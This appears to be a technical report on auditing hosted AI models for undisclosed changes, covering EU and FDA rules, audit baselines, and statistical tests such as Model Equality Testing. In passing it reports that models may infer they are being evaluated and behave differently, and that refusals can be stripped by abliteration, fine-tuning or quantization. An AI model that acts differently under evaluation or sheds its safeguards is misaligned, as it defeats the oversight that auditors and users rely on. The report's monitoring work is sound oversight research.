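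*Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The data may come from the organizations that use the system or from "other sources", so a provider could include results from its own change tests or an outside auditor's. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems.

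### Deferred dates and missing guidance

The amending regulation deferred the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Until then, changed systems do not have to be reassessed against these requirements.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to describe every update as minor. A baseline from just before the relevant date would help to test that description, although the regulation does not specify whether a new hosted model counts as a significant change in design.

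The Commission has been slow to explain the rules. It published draft guidelines in May 2026, though they were due in February. They cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the obligations is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission later extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). In June, Schnurr still described guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring after sale, which could leave providers of Annex III systems three months to use them.

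### Where CERRE finds the line unclear

Schnurr illustrates the problem with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
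- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor moves to a newer version of the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly affects accuracy.

Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria for such cases, with numerical thresholds where feasible and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU medical device regulators already have such examples for software. He also proposes sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the arrangements for human oversight. His categories would include revised system prompts and replaced filters as well as retraining, and so would cover most of the served configuration.

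Several small updates could also add up to a large change even if none is substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on the cumulative effect, while leaving routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, would presumably welcome that exemption. The cumulative check is a good idea whoever benefits, and an audit-day baseline suits it well, because a provider that compares each version only with the previous one can miss drift that a comparison with the original would reveal.

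His hospital example is more troubling. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and its scores feed a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated their systems on the old scores, and the ward alarm may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. An auditor who sent the alarm system the same test inputs as before would correctly find that it had not changed.

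The draft classification guidelines partly address such chains. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, they treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This helps establish that the chain is high-risk, but it doesn't determine which vendor must reassess it when one part changes. For now, the duty in Article 72 to monitor interactions is probably the most useful provision.

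Companies often test an updated model by routing a random share of an existing service's users to it. Schnurr asks whether such a trial is research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it is deployment, a high-risk system might need a new assessment before the trial starts.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize certain future changes together with the device by setting them out in a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. Manufacturers can use a plan on all three main routes to market: the 510(k) route for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket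 approval for the riskiest devices. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one.

The first part is the *description of modifications*, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A general promise to improve the algorithm would not be enough. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA recommends limiting the number of changes, and *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) reports that the agency expects a reason for each.

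The second part, the *modification protocol*, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and asks the manufacturer to show which parts of the protocol apply to which modification. The manufacturer therefore commits to a method of testing before it has any results.

The last part of the plan is the *impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it has to consider the changes both individually and together, so the manufacturer must address the cumulative effect of updates before making the first one.

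A change falls outside the plan if the plan's description does not include it or if it takes the device beyond its intended use, a limit Healthcare Dive also reports. Even a described change falls outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for example by skipping a test. Any such change generally requires a new submission, even if it is an improvement.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a notified body would do something similar for medical devices that require one, but a recruitment vendor would both write and assess its own plan. The FDA's approach makes it easier to check later whether a change was planned, because the regulator already has a specific list of planned changes and a set of tests.

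### A triage tool whose model changes overnight

Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency. The software sends each patient's description of their symptoms to a language model on another company's servers and turns the reply into a priority. A notified body has certified the tool in the EU, and the FDA has authorized it in the United States. Later, the company that runs the model replaces it with a new one under the same name. The new model is better at most medical questions, but it more often underrates chest pain when the patient describes it in broken English.

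In the EU, the tool could be high-risk on both grounds, because it is a medical device and Annex III also lists emergency patient triage. Under the amended Article 43(3), such a tool goes through the assessment procedure for medical devices. It remains unclear which of the two starting dates applies, so a cautious toolmaker would prepare for December 2027. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety laws already give equivalent protection. It may then limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 25 but not those in Articles 43 and 72.

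In practice, the model company changed the triage tool, although it may never have heard of the tool. The toolmaker's own code is the same as the day before. Under the definition of substantial modification, it does not matter who caused the change. If replacing the model affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, and the toolmaker had not planned for the replacement, the certified tool has undergone a substantial modification.

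Article 25 makes a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Read literally, this could make a model company the provider of a triage tool when it changes the model the tool uses. The more sensible reading is that the company has changed its own model, and the toolmaker is still the provider of the product it sells under its own name. The forthcoming guidelines should include this reading. In the United States the answer is simpler because the toolmaker is the manufacturer and is responsible for the device.

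At first, only the model company would know that the model had changed. Article 53 requires it to keep its documentation up to date, but not to warn each customer before a change. The toolmaker would know in time only if its contract required notice. Otherwise it would depend on its own monitoring, which can be slow. If the tool used to underrate the urgency of 2% of patients and now underrates 3%, the toolmaker would need correct urgency ratings for about 1,400 patients to have an 80% chance of noticing, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In a department that sees 100 patients a day, collecting those ratings would take two weeks if clinicians reviewed every case, and longer if they didn't.

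When a model change calls for a new assessment, the toolmaker is responsible for getting one. Under the EU rules, this duty seems to begin as soon as the change happens, because Article 43(4) does not require the toolmaker to know about it. The model company's obligations to the toolmaker depend mostly on their written agreement. If that agreement doesn't cover model changes, the toolmaker may have broken the law even though the model company has not breached the agreement.

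An FDA plan would not help the toolmaker either, because such a plan works only if the toolmaker controls when the model changes. Even if the plan listed a move to a newer version of the hosted model, its protocol would require tests before release, and the model company released the new model to patients before the toolmaker could run those tests.

A *dated model version* would give the toolmaker that control. This is a model name that includes a release date and that the supplier promises not to reuse for a different model. The toolmaker could keep the old version in service while it tested the new one on a reserved set of cases, then decide whether to switch. Because the toolmaker would be making the change itself, both the FDA's protocol and the EU's duty to reassess would have a clear starting point. The control is temporary because suppliers retire old versions, so the contract should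 guarantee enough time for a new assessment. A dated name also may not keep the filters or the hardware the same, and it depends on the supplier keeping its promise. At least one host has redirected one model name to another model, a case described under "Frequent checks that read one output token".

The toolmaker can check the promise with an outside change test. When the notified body assessed the tool, the toolmaker would record a baseline from the model company's endpoint, using the same account, region and settings as the tool. It would then compare the endpoint with that baseline every night. After an alarm, nurses could rank patients without the tool while the toolmaker reran its clinical tests. The alarm would also show roughly when the model changed, so the hospital would know which patients' priorities to review.

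## What to define and record at the time of the audit

The toolmaker needs to define "the same model" before collecting any data for its nightly comparison. If the model company moves to new chips and a few words in the answers change, the triage tool may still count as the one the notified body assessed. If the company removes a safety filter, the tool no longer counts as the same, even if nearly all the answers stay the same. The auditor should settle such cases on audit day, because after an alarm the provider will have a reason to argue that the change was minor.

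*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), written from a regulator's point of view, defines an *instance* of a model as its exact weights, including any fine-tuning and quantization, together with its system prompt and sampling settings. An auditor of a public service has to add filters, tools and routing to this definition, since they also affect what users receive.

The definition then needs a list of every layer of the served configuration, marking which ones the provider must keep fixed, which it may change with notice, and which it may change freely. It also needs a tolerance, which might require that the refusal rate on a stored set of harmful requests stay within two percentage points of its value on the day of the audit. An outsider can test only the tolerance, but the list is still useful because the provider can use it to see what to declare. Recent experiments give some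 idea of which layers to keep fixed.

### Weights and numerical precision

*Fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model, can change the model's behaviour far beyond the task it is trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when asked selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

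Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when it uses ordinary business data rather than deliberately flawed data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment that gave open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters further training on 5,000 pairs of support messages about bookings. On a collection of harmful requests, the models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

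*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions, and found that they often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. An auditor who sets a tolerance on only one benchmark could therefore pass a model that has become more dangerous in another respect. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks and separately counts refusals of harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Auditors could do the same, but should set a tolerance for each benchmark as well as for the average.

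Quantization is harder to notice, because a compressed model can keep nearly all of its general ability. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer. In nine combinations, the quality of the answers stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats. Three milder formats changed refusals by less than 3 points, as counted by a judge model. A rule against all quantization would therefore be stricter than necessary, but the auditor needs to know the exact format.

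A host can also reduce precision without changing the weights. While a model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the *KV cache*, which many hosts compress to save space. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested the effect on eleven models (*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, 2026). Under a standard 8-bit setting in vLLM, a widely used serving program, a Qwen model complied with 30.3% of the requests it had refused at full precision. A more precise 8-bit setting reduced this to 7.1%.

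Compression weakens refusals much more in some models than in others. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15%, while Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals even at 3 bits. Mistral's score on the usual measure of how well a model predicts text worsened by only 3%, so a host monitoring that score would have seen little sign of the lost refusals.

### Prompts, settings, filters, tools and routes

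Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They wanted to know whether a prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only more inclined to refuse. With H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F for the share of safe requests that it refuses, they calculated

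d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

All 13 models had a lower c under prompts that stressed refusal (0.30 on average) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55). The prompts had a much smaller effect on d′, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. An auditor who had stored only harmful requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones, so the baseline needs harmless requests too. The evidence is stronger for the ten open models than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini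 3.1 Pro, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

A prompt can also reduce harm without retraining. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a system prompt written for safety cut a Qwen3.5 model's average compliance with harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%.

Sampling settings matter less on average, but they make single answers unreliable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced different outcomes under different settings, such as refusal under one and compliance under another. Answers were less consistent at higher temperatures, but the seed also affected the outcome. An auditor therefore has to record the settings along with the answers.

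There is less evidence on filters. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not, so a customer can get different behaviour under the same model name. They also count tools and document retrieval among the layers that providers change, but do not measure their effect. Tools belong on the list mainly because a model that can run code or search the web can carry out tasks it could otherwise only describe.

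The route a request takes to the model can matter more than any of these, judging by an experiment in *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In June 2026, the author sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview both through Google's own service and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various hosts. The requests were sent at the same time and with the same system prompt. Eleven other models graded the answers. By their median count, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

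The version label did not explain the difference, since two routes within OpenRouter returned the same dated label, yet one complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. OpenRouter's compliance rate under that label, measured by a simpler method, also fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days. Turning off Google's documented filters made almost no difference, so the cause probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in a hidden prompt. Because the experiment covered one model name and used a system prompt that urged the model to be as helpful as possible, it is good evidence that such a gap can occur, but not that it is common.

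### Fingerprints designed to catch stolen models

Most existing methods for fingerprinting a model, or recognising it from its answers, are meant to help a developer detect a stolen copy even after a competitor has altered it. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), which studies image classifiers, lists *robustness* among the requirements for such fingerprints. A robust fingerprint still matches after changes such as fine-tuning or *pruning* (removing parts of the model). An auditor needs a fingerprint that stops matching after such changes, because fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals and a robust fingerprint would not detect it.

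Richardeau and colleagues demonstrated the problem with *abliterated* models, whose weights have been edited to disable refusals. LLMmap, a leading fingerprinting tool, generally identified the abliterated version as the original. That result is correct for a developer searching for stolen copies, but a regulator who relied on it would apply the safe model's audit to a model that no longer refuses. FLIPS, their own method, made this mistake less often; its results appear under "Matching a service to a library of models already assessed".

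A theft-detection fingerprint can still help identify which family of models a host is serving. Before using any fingerprint for more than that, an auditor can test it on an open model and several altered copies, such as one with a new system prompt, one at lower precision and one with its refusals disabled. If the fingerprint does not distinguish a copy from the original, a later match cannot rule out that kind of change.

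### Identifiers that providers supply

An *alias* is a model name that a provider redirects to newer versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine developers they examined also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version behind each alias. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

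OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier, a field called *system_fingerprint* that accompanies each answer. The company said the field identifies the backend configuration, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that something had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis logged this field from 11 March to 10 May 2026. They repeatedly sent batches of 100 identical requests to each of six model names, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The requests all came from one American account at a stable internet address, so nothing on the customer's side should have altered the field. They collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 for each name.

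| Model name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

An auditor could not use this field to detect a change in the model. Even for the name with the fewest values, two requests picked at random from the two months would have different values at least 81% of the time. Dated names had the same problem, though each had fewer values than its alias.

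A new system_fingerprint value might indicate different weights, or only a different group of servers running the same software. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the field covers, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted the values without comparing the answers that came with them. Their study rules out system_fingerprint as a stable reference, but it does not show that the models' behaviour changed 223 times, or at all.

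The values do contain some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name. If one of them began returning another version's values, the auditor would have good reason to ask OpenAI why. Auditors may lose this check, because OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

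### What providers publish about the version they serve

A provider could solve much of the identification problem by publishing which version its safety evaluations covered and letting outsiders check that the endpoint still serves it. A 2026 review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, examined whether the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts) connected the evaluated version to the one being served. None met the review's full criterion, which required a provider to identify the version it had evaluated, show users which version was answering them, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims.

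The review's four small tests of live services also found that behaviour could vary between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days. Because no public information linked the services to an evaluated version, the cause of these differences remained uncertain.

Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in August 2026 with a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing does not fully explain the gap. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them, while customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request, and customers could not verify that they were getting it. One person did the study's scoring,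 and a second checked the evidence.

### Baselines before and after release

Auditors often examine a model before its release, through a non-public endpoint. That endpoint may have different filters or a different system prompt from the public one, and the developer may continue training the model until launch. According to Abraham and Bucknall, some scores in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 were the highest that any of several internal versions achieved, including some versions without safeguards. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, which is one reason why results before release may not match behaviour afterwards.

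The auditor should take one baseline from the pre-release endpoint during the audit and another from the public endpoint on launch day. If the two match within the tolerance, the audit's findings apply to the public service, and later checks can use the public baseline. If they differ by more than that, the provider should explain the difference, or the auditor should repeat the safety tests on the public service.

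The audit record needs both the pre-release baseline and the public one. The pre-release baseline is the only link between the public service and the model that the auditor examined, while the public baseline makes it possible to distinguish changes made since launch from differences that already existed then.

### The record sheet

The auditor should complete the following record for each baseline.

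| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Name | The address, the exact model name requested, every identifier returned, and whether the name is an alias |
| Date and place | Start and end times, the server region if known, and where the requests came from |
| Account and route | Free, paid or business account, any special access, and the host or intermediary |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, maximum length and filter settings |
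| Context | The full system prompt, tool definitions, earlier messages and language |
| Reference answers | The full text of repeated answers to harmful, harmless and ordinary prompts, including errors and blocked requests |
| Logprobs | Every log probability the service returns, with its token and position |
| Safety results | Scores, grading instructions and the exact version of any model used as a grader |
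| Provider's statements | Weights version, precision of the weights and the cache, filters, and the services that use this version |
| Definition | The list of layers and the tolerance, with the provider's signature if possible |

Blocked requests belong in the record because they can reveal a filter. In the Gemini experiment, Google's service returned nothing in response to a request about a biological weapon, while the model gave a written refusal when the same request went through OpenRouter.

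Full answers are more useful to keep than scores, because the grader can be wrong or can change. A human rater who checked 105 of the automatic labels in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study agreed with only 72. An auditor who has kept the text can grade the old and new answers with the same tool. Collecting the answers over several days and at different hours is also sensible, so that the baseline includes the service's normal variation.

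Some of the prompts should stay private. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the model's answers change on the private prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have tuned it to pass the known test. Nobody can collect the audited version's answers to new prompts once that version is gone, so the baseline recorded at the audit should include many more private prompts than the first few checks will use. The provider will have all of these prompts in its logs, so the auditor should also mix them with ordinary requests and spread them over several accounts.

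### Commitments to ask for

No baseline can vouch for a version that does not exist yet. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof and experiments showing that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update. The auditor needs a chance to test the new version, and should ask the provider to agree in writing to:

- keep the dated name for one version, and give enough notice before retiring it to allow a new assessment;
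- log every change to prompts, filters, tools, routing or precision, and disclose it within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall propose such a duty for most of these layers, with a full re-evaluation if capabilities or refusals shift beyond a set threshold;
- state the numerical precision in use. Only one of the seven hosts in their sample, Together AI, published it for each model;
- run agreed tests before each update, and start a review if the results cross a threshold, an arrangement that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls a "compatibility gate";
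- provide an identifier that outsiders can verify, such as the content hash that the host Replicate gives each version, or the stronger evidence described under "Proof of identity from inside the provider's systems";
- permit repeated testing after the audit ends.

The auditor should obtain that permission before collecting the first baseline. Six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use so broadly that they might cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause restricting competitive use, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. An auditor who lost access would still have the baseline but could no longer compare it with the service.

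## Comparing samples of text from audit day and from today

An auditor who kept the model's answers from audit day and can still query the endpoint can send the same prompts again. The answers can differ by chance even if the model hasn't changed, so the auditor needs to know whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from a single *distribution*, meaning one fixed set of probabilities for every possible answer to every prompt. Statisticians call this the *two-sample problem*.

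### Re-running a benchmark

The older practice is to give the model the same questions twice and compare the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The versions were already known to differ because OpenAI offered them under separate dates, so the study measured by how much. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June.

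A score can be misleading about what changed. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite without working through the steps that the prompt asked for, so it did about as well as random guessing. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. An auditor who had kept only the original scores would have reported a large drop in programming ability, even though the code had improved.

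Total scores can also hide a change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed, because its new mistakes nearly cancelled out its corrections. Comparing answers question by question reveals such changes, but the auditor also has to know how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Auditors can measure this variation on audit day by running the whole set of questions twice.

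Safety tests are often too small to detect anything but a large shift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated the smallest change in behaviour that a test would detect 80% of the time at a false alarm rate of 5%. For a set of 35 harmful requests, that change was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so an auditor enforcing a tolerance of two percentage points would need roughly 1,100 to 4,800 harmful requests. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Some of that variation is sampling noise, but asking more questions would not remove any part that came from the servers.

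The setting in which the auditor repeats a test can matter more than the size of the test. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off, although its weights were the same. It would probably have passed a repeat test in the default setting, but the problem would have appeared if an operator later turned reasoning off to save money. Where a service lets customers control reasoning, the auditor should collect a baseline in each setting.

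Re-running tests often is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues calculated in 2025 that sending 100 multiple-choice algebra questions to GPT-4.1 once an hour would cost $332 a year, and a full safety benchmark with long answers would cost far more. DailyBench, a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Model Equality Testing

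*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers directly, without grading them for correctness. The tester chooses a set of prompts, collects the service's answers, and compares them with reference answers to the same prompts. If the model's weights are published, the tester can generate the reference answers by running a copy. For a closed model, they have to come from an earlier sample of the endpoint, such as the audit-day baseline.

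Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, let Q(y | x) be the same probability for today's service, and let π(x) be the share of the test devoted to prompt x. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt and answer

H₁: the two sides differ for at least one prompt and answer

Nobody can list these probabilities, because even a 50-token answer has more possible forms than a tester could ever sample. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two. Their measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

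MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from today's service, E is the average over all such pairs, and k is a *kernel*, a function that scores how alike two answers are. If both collections come from the same distribution, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the three terms cancel on average. If the service has changed, answers tend to resemble others from their own collection more than those from the other collection, and the MMD is positive.

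The choice of kernel largely determines what the test can detect. A kernel that gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others could in principle detect any difference, but long answers drawn at random almost never coincide, so a small sample would contain hardly any matches to count. Gao and colleagues had the best results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

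k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The term in the sum is 1 if the tokens at position i match and 0 if they don't. Answers to different prompts score 0. The kernel is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

This kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect a change that affects only which tokens appear together. Suppose a model used to answer AC half the time and BD the other half, and now answers AD and BC equally often. Every answer has changed, but A and B are still equally common in the first position, and C and D in the second, so the true MMD is zero and no number of samples would reveal the change. Real changes to a model rarely leave all these frequencies the same, which is probably why the test works as well as it does.

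### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose the auditor sent one prompt twice on audit day and received ABC and ABD, where each letter is a token. Today the same prompt produces AEF and AEG. The two old answers match in two positions, as do the two new ones. Each old answer matches each new one only in the first position. The statistic is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor uses the permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers carry no information, and any other way of dividing the four answers into two pairs was equally likely. There are only three ways:

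| First pair | Second pair | Matches within each pair | Average matches between pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABD | AEF, AEG | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ABC, AEF | ABD, AEG | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| ABC, AEG | ABD, AEF | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

The *p-value* is the share of divisions that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. Here it is one in three, so an unchanged model would produce such a result a third of the time, even though the old and new answers look quite different and the real division gives the largest possible statistic. The sample is too small to support any conclusion.

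With three answers from each day, there are ten ways to divide the pooled answers into two equal groups, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. With four, there are 35 ways, and the minimum is just under 3%. An auditor using the usual 5% threshold and only one prompt therefore needs at least four answers from each day, and many more if the change is subtle. Larger samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so the software tries a random selection.

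Gao and colleagues mostly calculated the p-value differently, by drawing fresh pairs of samples from the reference model and measuring how much the samples in each pair differed. An auditor of a closed service cannot do this once the provider has replaced the audited version. The permutation test needs only the answers already collected, and it had similar power in a smaller check on two models.

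### How often it detects a change

Gao and colleagues tested five open models, using sets of 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. Each model continued each extract for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The researchers compared the full-precision original with versions stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and with a version that carried a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With an average of 10 continuations per extract from each of the two versions being compared, the test's median power, or rate of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, with the false alarm rate set to 5%.

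Power varied greatly around that median. The test was weak at telling 16-bit from full precision. It always detected 8-bit storage in the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. For Gemma-2 9B, one of three further models, it reported a change in 6% of the tests on the 8-bit version and 6% of the tests on the original, so it could not tell them apart. It also missed that model's 4-bit version 88% of the time. This should worry an auditor, because Kadadekar found that some 4-bit formats can remove many of a model's refusals. An auditor can learn the test's power for a particular family of models only by trying it on altered copies, which nobody outside the provider can do with a closed model.

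Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test identified a Llama-3 8B model that had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, except when both were Llama models, and it detected large changes in temperature nearly as reliably.

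The choice of prompts can greatly affect how often the test detects a change. In one comparison, it detected 8-bit storage 11% of the time with English extracts and every time with French or Spanish ones. Using more prompts helped, provided that the number of answers grew in proportion, but using more varied tasks did not reliably help.

Many services return text without marking token boundaries, so the tester has to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama-3 8B, this reduced the detection rate from 93% to 38% for the 4-bit version and from 79% to 30% for the 8-bit version. With 50 answers per prompt instead of 10, the rates rose to 100% and 96%. Gao and colleagues estimated that even a test of that size would cost less than $5 on a commercial endpoint.

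Independent comparisons have been less favourable to Model Equality Testing. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 290 altered copies of five models, many with very small alterations, and it achieved an AUC of 0.670. They achieved 0.878 by re-running 100 algebra questions and comparing accuracy on each question instead of the total. Model Equality Testing was cheaper, at $146 a year for the same hourly schedule. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine models. This time Model Equality Testing did better than the algebra questions and reached an AUC of 0.88 when run at temperature 0, for $67 a year. A benchmark re-run can therefore be more sensitive than Model Equality Testing, although comparing only total scores wastes much of the information in the answers. In both comparisons, methods that read a single token of each answer detected small changes better and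 cost much less.

### The Llama endpoints in summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta published and accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful. Eleven endpoints differed. Amazon and Perplexity failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one.

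Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers varied less than the reference model's, which suggests different sampling settings or some other change in how Perplexity served the model. The test cannot identify the cause. A large distance also does not necessarily mean that a service has become worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies, and some of the endpoints that differed were more accurate than the reference.

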